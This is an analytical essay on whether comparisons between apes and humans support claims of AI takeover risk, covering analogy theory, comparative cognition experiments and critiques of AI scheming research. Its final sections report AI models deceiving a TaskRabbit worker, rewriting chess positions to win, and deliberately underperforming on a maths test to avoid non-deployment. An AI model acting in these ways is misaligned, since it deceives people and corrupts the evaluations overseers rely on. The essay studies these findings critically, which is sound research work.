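# What comparisons between animal species can and cannot show about AI risk

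## The argument from apes to AI

Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and gorillas, and now decide whether those apes keep their forests. According to the ape comparison, if engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) that is more intelligent than humans, it may decide what happens to humans in much the same way. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, reached this conclusion before the comparison was made, telling an audience in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

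Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of animals from comparative cognition, the study of how mental abilities are similar and different across species. It also requires some logic, because we can't always learn something new about one case from its likeness to another.

*Control* is the power to decide what happens to an environment and to the others living in it. It differs from social rank, since a silverback outranks every gorilla in his group but has no say over where the logging road goes. It also differs from a wish to dominate, since the people who plan the road may never have thought about gorillas. Any harm the road does to the gorillas is *displacement*, in which one species suffers as a side effect of another's pursuit of its own ends. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking. The word "almost" is there because some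 tasks leave no room for improvement. For example, a person can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then no mind, however advanced, could beat that person in a fair game (Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025).

### Three versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in the preface of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, humans owe their dominant position to brain capabilities that other animals lack. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, and humankind would then depend on it as gorillas now depend on humans. Bostrom calls the original human advantage modest, but it grew because each generation built on what earlier ones had achieved. According to the book's page at Oxford University Press, human survival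 would depend on the superintelligence's goals, so this version of the argument does not imply that the outcome must be bad. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports Bostrom more bluntly comparing two primates, one "dominating the planet and the other at the edge of annihilation".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, coined the name "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The passage, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, begins about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with much more intelligent machines. Starting with the gorillas' ancestors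 matters because it puts humans in the position of makers as well as rivals. Russell also compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of an advanced alien civilisation, but notes that people have some say over AI.

Russell's version of the argument depends on how he defines intelligence and power. In *Human Compatible*, he counts a person or a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. In the same essay, he rejects the idea that AI climbs a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program does the reverse. He expects no single moment at which AI passes humans. The danger he describes requires only a highly competent machine and people who have specified its objectives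 badly, even if the machine is not hostile and never becomes conscious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001. They prefer to use chimpanzees for the comparison with humans. They call intelligence the source of all human power and divide it into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. Bees build hives and beavers build dams because their genes equip them to, whereas a human can look at a dam, work out how it holds, and build one. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a single chimpanzee does sometimes kill a single human, yet humans are the ones trying to keep chimpanzees from accidentally going extinct. Their conclusion goes much further than Bostrom's or Russell's. They expect every human to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

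On this view, humans have a *domain-general ability* that beavers lack. Such an ability, like learning or reasoning, helps with many unlike tasks, while a *specialist ability* serves one kind of task. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can reach places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot say how it works. Humans share 95% of their DNA with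 chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, assumes for the sake of argument that some factors in human brains add up to one central capacity for learning.

Other writers use animals to argue the reverse. The technology writer Kevin Kelly holds that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Bats and octopuses, which have skills no human has, are natural examples for that view. In *Chimps can do something that AI can’t*, Flam (2025) suspects that humans, as hierarchical primates, instinctively confuse superior intelligence with dominance, and so imagine that a smarter machine must take over.

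### The argument in steps

With the differences between its authors set aside, the argument has four steps.

1. Humans exceed apes in some domain-general ability.
2. That ability explains why humans have control and apes do not.
3. AI will exceed humans in the same ability, by a margin that matters.
4. Control will follow, and AI systems will decide what happens to humans.

Step 1 raises a measurement problem, discussed in *How abilities are compared fairly across species and machines*. The evidence on whether steps 1 and 3 concern a single ability is in *Is there one general ability across animals, and across AI models?*, and the apparent counterexamples are in *What specialist senses and skills show*. Step 2 is discussed in *Why humans, and not other apes, gained control of the planet*, and the margin in step 3 in *Can the step from ape to human be repeated above the human level?* Step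 4 needs evidence on the record among animals, discussed in *Do more intelligent species control less intelligent ones?*, and on what might stop that record from applying to machines, discussed in *How AI systems differ from a rival species*.

The four steps don't establish that a superintelligence would harm people, which requires a further claim about its goals. Someone could accept all four and still expect to live well under a superintelligence that cared about people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have strange preferences and to destroy humanity while pursuing them, without hating people. Such displacement fits what happened to the apes better than conquest does, since people could clear forests without hating gorillas.

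Russell's definitions make step 2 close to true by definition. If intelligence is success in achieving one's objectives, and power is success in achieving them whatever others do, then the gorilla example adds no support to the claim that greater intelligence brings power. The same problem threatens any account that infers human intelligence from human achievements. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans have built an advanced technological civilisation and chimpanzees have not, and takes this as a sign that the two are on different levels. That is a fair way to point at a difference, but step 2 says that a difference in ability *explains* the civilisation, so the civilisation cannot also be the measure of ability. The steps make a claim about the world only if someone can measure ability without looking at who ended up in charge.

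Step 2 also competes with other explanations of human control. Transpolitica attributes physically weaker humans' ability to hold off gorillas, elephants and tigers to technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Of these, only cunning is clearly a property of an individual mind. A tranquilliser gun depends on knowledge built up over generations, and some researchers explain human control mainly by such accumulated culture.

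### What an analogy needs

Arguments of this form have occupied philosophers since Aristotle. Each has a source, the case people know about, and a target, the case they are asking about. The two share certain features, the source has a further feature, and the arguer infers that the target has it as well. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set such arguments out in two columns in 1966. The ape comparison in that form looks roughly like this:

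| | Humans and apes (source) | AI and humans (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Humans exceed apes in domain-general ability | AI exceeds humans in domain-general ability (step 3) |
| Likeness | The ancestors of apes gave rise to humans | Humans give rise to AI |
| Difference | Apes had no say in how humans turned out | Humans design and train AI, and can decline to build it |
| Difference | Humans never needed apes to keep them alive | AI systems run on hardware and electricity that people supply |
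| Inference | Humans control what happens to apes | AI will control what happens to humans |

John Stuart Mill thought that every similarity adds some probability to the conclusion, unless it is known to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting similarities fails because nothing determines what counts as a single similarity, and because advocates of an analogy list similarities while its critics list differences. A closer similarity can even make an argument worse. For example, one might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life.

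Hesse judged an analogy by the connections within each column rather than the resemblances across them. Her causal condition requires the shared feature to cause the further feature in the source. Her other main condition is that nobody has found an essential difference, which would be the absence from the target of something central to that causal connection. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, then discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so for Hesse the discovery defeated the analogy, however many other resemblances remained.

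Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes a looser version of this test. An arguer must clearly state the connection in the source case (here, apes and humans) and have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case (humans and AI), with no known difference in a feature on which the connection depends. Which differences matter therefore varies with the conclusion. If the conclusion is about control, it probably doesn't matter that AI runs on silicon rather than in cells, but it may matter a great deal that people own the data centres. Some differences favour AI. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one nerve impulse, present hardware could still run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. They add that engineers could copy a brilliant machine, whereas Einstein's genius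 died with him. If they are right, the gap between humans and AI may become larger than the gap between apes and humans.

Step 2 of the ape comparison therefore has to meet the causal condition, and step 4 depends on there being no critical difference. Some analogies succeed without a known cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, guessed that lightning too would be drawn to metal points, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He had a strong correlation and an easy test. The ape comparison relies on the history of one planet, and a full-scale test of step 4 would be the very event that people who make the comparison want to prevent.

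A stricter standard comes from Stuart Russell's own early research. In 1987 Todd Davies and Russell proposed that an analogy becomes a valid deduction when the arguer knows a *determination rule*, Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ), which states that the factors P₁ to Pₘ together fix the outcome Q. Suppose that year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together fix the price of a used car. Then two cars that match on all six must have the same price. For the gorilla problem, the rule would have to be that relative domain-general ability fixes which party has control. Given that rule, the single case of humans and apes would show which way control goes, and the conclusion about AI would follow from step 3 with certainty. Without it, other factors may also matter, such as numbers, hands, the time available to build up knowledge, and one party's dependence on the other. The two sides disagree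 about whether this rule holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general objection that establishing such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

### One case, two explanations

Some arithmetic shows how much evidence a single case can provide. Someone starts out giving a 50% chance to each of two explanations of human control. On explanation A, superior domain-general ability is enough to give any kind of agent control. On explanation B, humans gained control through culture that built up over many generations, which required individual ability among other things. This person then observes that the most able species on Earth is also the one in control.

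A predicts this strongly; say the probability of the observation, if A is true, is 0.9. But B predicts it too. A species can hardly build up knowledge unless its members are good learners, so the species that did so would probably be the most able one in any case. Say 0.8. The *likelihood ratio* is the first number divided by the second, and Bayes' theorem says how to use it:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1 × (0.9 / 0.8) = 1.125

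Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of about 53%, so the observation moves an undecided person by about three percentage points. If the same observation had been unlikely under B, with a probability of 0.1, the ratio would have been 9 and the resulting probability 90%. Reaching 90% with cases as weak as the first would take nineteen independent ones, but Earth has produced only one technological species.

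The numbers are invented, but any observation that two explanations predict about equally well does little to favor either one. This applies to critics of the comparison too, since human control of the planet hardly supports the cultural explanation either. Cases where the two explanations predict different things would be much more useful for deciding between them.

The argument also faces what Bayesians call the problem of old evidence. Everyone who has estimated the risk from AI already knew that humans control gorillas, so their starting estimates should already reflect this, and a reminder gives them no reason to raise those estimates. The philosopher Wesley Salmon avoided the problem by using analogies earlier, to show that a new hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a non-negligible starting probability.

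### Possibility, likelihood and illustration

Whether the ape comparison succeeds therefore depends on what it is used to show. One case is enough to show that something is possible. An animal without claws, armour or poison came to decide the fate of stronger animals, mostly without meaning them harm, so this can happen. Russell's reply to Kelly uses the comparison in this way. In a passage quoted in the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, Russell observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. Humans therefore do not beat chimpanzees on every dimension of intelligence, but this has been "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". Kelly's argument depends on the claim that there is nothing to fear if intelligence has no single scale, and one counterexample refutes that claim. The reviewer takes Russell to be defending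 only a modest thesis, that AI will at some point become smarter than humans if technology keeps advancing, and that people should perhaps worry about it. Darwin was similarly modest when he argued that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against the facts.

A comparison needs even less support when it is used only as an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares open their first chapter with a parable in which gods compete, each backing a family of species. The god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The others are baffled, and a god of bacteria remarks that in billions of years brains have not been much of an advantage. The story makes the argument more vivid for readers who already accept it, but it gives readers who agree with the god of bacteria no new reason to change their minds. Yudkowsky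 and Soares call it a parable and do not claim that it gives such a reason.

Using the comparison to estimate how likely the outcome is requires far more support than the other two uses, and readers can easily slip from those into this one. The prediction that everyone will die is a claim of near certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares base it on more than chimpanzees. They end their chapter on human intelligence by asking what happens when machines get better at what made humans unique. Their case that humans will go extinct comes later, and they base it on how companies train AI systems and how little engineers understand of what happens inside them. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that people tend to use analogies, a weaker form of argument than deduction or statistics, in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. For the ape comparison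 to support an estimate, its steps would need evidence of their own, beginning with a measure of ability that works for apes, humans and machines and does not treat being in control as proof of ability.

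## How abilities are compared fairly across species and machines

Nobody can observe an ability directly. A psychologist sees which box a dog walks to, or reads a language model's answer, and infers what produced that behaviour. Psychologists call the behaviour *performance* and the underlying ability *competence*. An animal may have the competence but perform badly because it is frightened or has just eaten, or it may lack the competence but perform well by a method the experimenter never thought of. Steps 1 and 3 of the ape comparison are claims about competence, but all the evidence for them comes from performance.

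### From a score to an ability

Dogs once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of something that has gone out of sight. In one standard test, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves it out of the dog's sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later researchers found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the food (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, 2025). Several other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

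Some arithmetic shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose that animals of two species remember where food is on 80% of trials, and that both notice the hiding 95% of the time. Animals of one species want the food enough to search on 90% of trials, and animals of the other on only 50%. If success requires all three, and the three are independent, the expected scores are:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 68%

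0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 38%

These scores are invented. Anyone who took them as measures of memory would conclude that one species remembers almost twice as well as the other, even though their memories are identical.

The British psychologist Euan Macphail used this problem to challenge his whole field. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he reviewed learning experiments on fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, looking for evidence of differences in intelligence that differences in senses, body or motivation could not explain. He found none that convinced him, and proposed assuming that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent until someone shows otherwise.

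It takes a lot of work to show that a difference in performance between species reflects a difference in ability. An experimenter cannot make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common scale of hunger. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested varying hunger widely within each species instead. If goldfish do worse than rats at every level of hunger, hunger does not explain the difference. The experimenter must then do the same for the size of the reward, the brightness of the signal and anything else that might matter. This list is open-ended, so a defender of Macphail's hypothesis can always attribute the difference to something that nobody has varied yet.

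Macphail called his proposal a null hypothesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives a reason not to accept it by default. In statistics, the design of an experiment justifies treating "no effect" as the default. A broad claim about animal minds has no such design behind it, so it needs its own arguments. Macphail also exempted humans, whose advantage he attributed to language. His challenge therefore does not undermine step 1, but it raises the possibility that humans have one special ability rather than more of an ability that all vertebrates share.

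### Morgan's canon and the human standard

In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans astonished crowds by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Hans had learned to respond to cues that his owner gave unconsciously. The case is the standard illustration of *Morgan's canon*, a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one could fairly explain the behavior. The lower process is usually associative learning. For example, a cat shut in a puzzle box may hit the latch by accident, get out, and hit it sooner the next time, without understanding how the latch works.

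Many philosophers now reject Morgan's canon as a general rule. Psychologists have used "lower" to contrast reflexes with conscious thought, sensing with conceptual reasoning, and associative learning with other kinds of learning, and these contrasts don't form a single ranking. Appealing to simplicity doesn't justify the rule either, because an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. For example, when chimpanzees seem to understand what others can see, a critic can attribute each result to a learned rule about behaviour, but may need a new rule for every experiment. The canon can also reinforce itself, because if researchers always choose associative learning when two explanations fit, it will look more widespread than it is, which then becomes a reason to choose it again.

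Morgan himself argued from evolution rather than simplicity. He thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and so must be rarer. This makes a higher faculty less likely at the outset, though good evidence can overturn that assumption. The argument has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which has no animal ancestors and learned from text that people wrote.

The opposite mistake is to judge other minds against an inflated picture of human thought as always rational, self-aware and independent of help from the surroundings. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation* in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. It leads experimenters to overlook unequal test conditions. In some comparisons, a child sat on a familiar adult's lap and interacted with another human, while the chimpanzee faced a stranger of another species through a sheet of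 Plexiglas. If the child does better, these conditions may explain the difference.

Experimenters can avoid both mistakes by looking at more than success. Alex Taylor and other researchers in comparative cognition recommend *signature testing*, in which experimenters record the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases. Minds that work differently may reach the same score, but they are less likely to make the same errors.

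### Ayumu and the numbers

A memory test at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute is the animal experiment that comes up most often in arguments about AI. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that young chimpanzees had better working memory for numerals than human adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

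Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with three chimpanzee mothers and their young. One mother, Ai, had been the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals. When the young were four, the researchers began teaching the animals to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, wherever they appeared. In a harder version introduced about a year later, white squares covered the other numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first, and it had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. With five numerals, a random guesser would succeed once in 120 attempts.

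For the comparison with humans, the researchers also limited the viewing time. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares replaced them. The shortest duration is about as long as a human eye movement, so nobody could look from numeral to numeral. Ai, her son Ayumu and nine university students took this test. Ai and the students became less accurate as the viewing time shortened, and Ai scored below the human average at every duration. Ayumu was about 80% accurate at all three durations and clearly outperformed the students at the two shorter ones.

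The chimpanzees and students had the same screen and instructions but different preparation. Ayumu had worked with numerals on that screen for years and had practised the version with white squares. In the test, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. Inoue and Matsuzawa could point out that Ayumu's accuracy was steady from his first session on the timed version, but he had already had his long training by then.

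In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched the accuracy of the chimpanzee Ayumu after practice. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two students substantially outperformed him after training. Two people are a large enough sample here because the original claim was that adult humans lack a capacity young chimpanzees have.

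Matsuzawa did not accept the point. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that he could not believe scientists would train themselves to beat a chimpanzee. According to The Independent, he still maintained at a scientific meeting in Boston that chimpanzees "have a better working memory than us".

Results on longer sequences give him some support. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online as a game, and about 170 people played it. Sixty-six came within five percentage points of Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less. That overstates how well people do, because the researchers selected players who already got more than 75% of five-numeral trials right. The game was also easier than the original because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. With nine numerals, players succeeded on only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the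 best player succeeded on 18%. Chimpanzees have reportedly scored 80% with eight. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees were still ahead, but half of their players had completed 24 trials or fewer, and players with more practice scored better. No one in these studies gave people years of training on eight or nine numerals, so this comparison has the same flaw as the first.

Roberts and Quillinan also tested Matsuzawa's explanation for the difference, that the meanings humans attach to symbols interfere with remembering their positions. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean less to them, but they did worse with colours, letters, arrows and arbitrary shapes than with numerals. People usually got the first numeral right even when there were nine, which suggests that they could read the display but quickly lost track of where the numerals had been.

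Some chimpanzees do seem to be faster. In a later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, the animals learned two-digit numerals. Ayumu and another chimpanzee responded in about 700 milliseconds, while human adults took 1,000 to 1,500. These adults were also new to the task.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim that young chimpanzees with long training beat untrained human adults at remembering where numerals flashed up, and may keep an advantage over trained adults on long sequences. This task tests a small part of working memory. Another study tested whether chimpanzees could keep updating what they remembered, by having them search boxes for food without returning to any they had already tried. The best performers remembered at least four boxes and one young animal more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably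 similar to our own*. Unlike people, the chimpanzees did not use a search strategy to make the task easier, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*. Matsuzawa's review, *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), lists tasks at which chimpanzees did worse than humans, including imitation and matching perceptions across senses.

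Stuart Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly used the digit result, but the reply still holds because any ability in which an animal beats humans would support it equally well. The digit result is a much weaker example than people who repeat it tend to assume.

### Self-control and changes of mind

Ayumu's case involved very few animals. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species of birds and mammals on two simple tasks. In the first, an animal learned to find food under one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another. To succeed, it had to resist going back to the first container. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped it for a transparent one, and the animal had to go to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting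 the wall.

Species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores much better than brain volume adjusted for body size, which many researchers had expected to matter more. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but those living in larger groups did not. The ape comparison needs a measured mental ability that increases with brain size and does not depend on who controls the planet, and this result seems to offer one.

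Results from birds soon complicated it. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* (Kabadayi et al., 2016) reports how three members of the crow family did on the cylinder task. Ravens made no errors, and the other two species were right more than 90% of the time, although a raven's brain is a small fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain volume may matter less than the number of nerve cells, which birds pack more densely, or the task may be too easy to separate apes from ravens.

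There are also doubts about what the cylinder measures. Van Horik and colleagues (2018, *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*) raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave them two tasks with transparent obstacles. A bird's score on one task poorly predicted its score on the other, though both were supposed to measure self-control. Experience with one transparent obstacle improved performance on the next, and generally more persistent birds made more errors. An animal that has never met glass may hit the cylinder because it doesn't know what glass is, and one that badly wants food may keep pushing. Macphail raised the same objections, and testing more species does not remove them, because species differ in experience and appetite.

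*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf et al., 2025), a study in *Science* of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, shows how experimenters can rule out such explanations one at a time. Each chimpanzee received a clue about which of two boxes held food and chose one. It then received a clue favouring the other box and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food, and others were weak, such as hearing the box rattle when shaken. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker.

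An animal that followed only the latest clue would always switch, so varying the order of the clues rules this out. It might still follow the most striking clue and forget the other. To test this, the researchers used three boxes, with strong, weak and no evidence, and took away the box with strong evidence. The chimpanzees then preferred the box with weak evidence, so they had kept that evidence in mind while acting on the stronger evidence. In another experiment, new evidence changed their choices more than repeated evidence did. Finally, the researchers undermined a clue, for instance by showing that a stone had made the rattle. The chimpanzees became less inclined to choose the box that the clue had pointed to, although nothing had made the other box more attractive. A critic could devise an associative rule for each of these results, but the rules would have little in common, whereas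 weighing evidence explains them all.

### Testing machines as one tests animals

Voudouris and colleagues propose that researchers treat AI systems as comparative psychologists learned to treat animals. A machine can fail a test designed for humans even though it has the ability being tested, or pass without having it. Researchers can address both problems by varying the test and seeing what changes. For example, large language models, which are trained to predict text, used to make surprising mistakes when adding large numbers. These models read text in chunks called tokens. Common numbers such as 99 and 100 may each be a single token, so the tokens in a long number may not line up with the columns of the sum. Making a model group digits from the right greatly improved its answers, which suggests that it could do the arithmetic but the format had hidden this ability, much as the container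 had hidden the dogs' ability.

Voudouris and colleagues take their example of the opposite error from image recognition. Some neural networks (programs that learn from examples through many layers of simple units) labelled photographs as accurately as people did. When researchers altered the images in ways no human would notice, the networks' accuracy fell sharply, because they had relied largely on textures and other surface features. Voudouris and colleagues compare the networks to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

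Buckner is less sure that this counts against the networks. In many of these tests, the network had to pick a label from a fixed list and couldn't answer that a picture looks like a gibbon but isn't one. People given the same restriction could often guess which label a network had chosen, even for images that looked meaningless. The textures may also be real clues that human eyes are too weak to use.

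Buckner similarly argues that critics who say a network needs millions of examples and a child needs one are counting all of the network's examples but only some of the child's. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the infant's brain replays the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that a fair count would credit the infant with tens of thousands of examples. This correction does not show that networks learn as efficiently as children.

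Researchers have also given machines tests designed for animals. The Animal-AI Testbed, which opened in 2019, recreates experiments from comparative cognition in a simulated three-dimensional space where a program searches for rewards. Its 300 tasks included detours, hidden objects, simple tools and waiting for a better reward. In 2022, a team led by Voudouris compared programs with children aged six to ten. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. The programs were of a much older kind than today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI. The method is still useful because a task that requires no language can be given to a crow, a child or a machine.

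### Ape language and AI scheming

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, think their field's studies of AI *scheming* have repeated a famous failure of animal psychology, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

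Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, almost like a human child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla, Koko, had learned more than 1,000 signs and invented her own combinations. By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to holding conversations with apes.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, also hoped to show that apes could form sentences. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and recorded Nim's exchanges with trainers to count the signs. From the recordings, he found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repetitions of *give*, *orange*, *me* and *eat*. Terrace proposed a simpler explanation, that Nim had learned to keep signing for things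 he liked until he got a treat. Nobody had tested this against the idea that apes form sentences. Washoe's "water bird" may likewise have been two separate signs, one for the water and one for the bird. After Terrace published, most of the funding for ape-language research disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no agreed account of what would count as evidence, and language that assumes the conclusion. In one widely repeated story, the model GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model could not.

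Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of controls applies to many experiments in which a model receives one instruction and then information that favours a conflicting goal, and the researchers report how often it abandons the first. They suggest a comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If it abandons its instruction just as often, the original result shows how models handle conflicting instructions and is not particular evidence of a wish to escape control. Some other findings are stronger. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. They object only that the study also counted unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

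They do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their paper draws an analogy between two fields whose studies share faults of method. The similarity is a reason to check the AI studies, but it is not evidence that their conclusions are false. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne says the paper had a mixed reception. He finds its recommendations hard to dispute and suspects that people disagree about how far existing studies fall short of them.

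Defenders of those studies have a good reply on controls: an experiment needs a baseline to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but it may not need one to look for any failure at all, since a single clear case refutes the claim that the model always follows its rules. They can also reasonably defend describing models as having aims. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose character's crimes reveal little about the actor's own wishes. But people who use an AI system deal mostly with one character, the assistant. If that character reliably behaves as though it had aims, talking about its aims helps predict what it will do, whatever is true of the underlying system.

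The collapse of ape-language research may also have gone too far. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, gave 660 unfamiliar spoken requests to a bonobo named Kanzi and to a two-year-old girl, and took steps to keep the speaker from cueing them. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and the girl 66%. Kanzi was eight years old, and understanding requests requires much less than holding a conversation. Still, a different test showed that an ape could do more with language than Nim's recordings suggested.

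### Humans and models on the same trials

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to test humans and models under equal conditions. The team converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers into a common format, which software turns into a web page for human participants and a matching prompt for a model. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments test common-sense judgments, such as who deserves blame for an accident or where a moving object will go.

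Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the main score measures resemblance to people. For each experiment, the researchers took the average human response and the average model response to every item, and calculated *R*², the square of the correlation between them. A value of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with the human ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The best model scores were 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. The researchers also split the human participants into two groups to estimate how consistent people are with each other, and got between 0.92 and 0.95.

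Noise in the experiments does not seem to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages matched the original human data with a score of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments.

A low score here does not necessarily mean low ability, since a model that predicted where a ball will land better than people do would also score below 1. Wu and colleagues doubt that superhuman answers explain their results, because humans averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% on the 11 experiments with reported accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant, but 11 experiments are too few to rule out a real difference in either direction. Step 3 concerns accuracy and success, so most of CogGym is only indirectly relevant to it. The models tested had also improved much faster at mathematics and coding than in their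 resemblance to people.

Even here, the humans and models were not tested under quite the same conditions. A human sample contains many people who disagree, while one model gives nearly the same answer each time. To compare the spread of opinion, the researchers had to ask each model to describe how responses would be distributed, which they did not ask of the humans. Unlike with a chimpanzee, it is unclear whether a model is more like one participant or a whole population.

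Language models add a problem that Macphail never had to consider, because their training data may include thousands of papers that describe such tests and give the answers. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing models the experimental materials and asking for the title of the paper they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175. Its recall of titles was not significantly related to how closely it matched the human data. This is reassuring, although a model might learn an experiment's results without being able to recall the paper's title.

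Changing the wording is a more direct check. In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*, Ullman (2023) took a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and therefore expects chocolate. He made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same check works on any successor, since a model that understands the story should change its answer when the facts change and keep it when only the phrasing changes.

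Motivation can also affect a model's test score. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of mathematics questions correctly. It then did worse, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. A poor score may be as weak a measure of such a model's ability as it is of the ability of a rat that isn't hungry.

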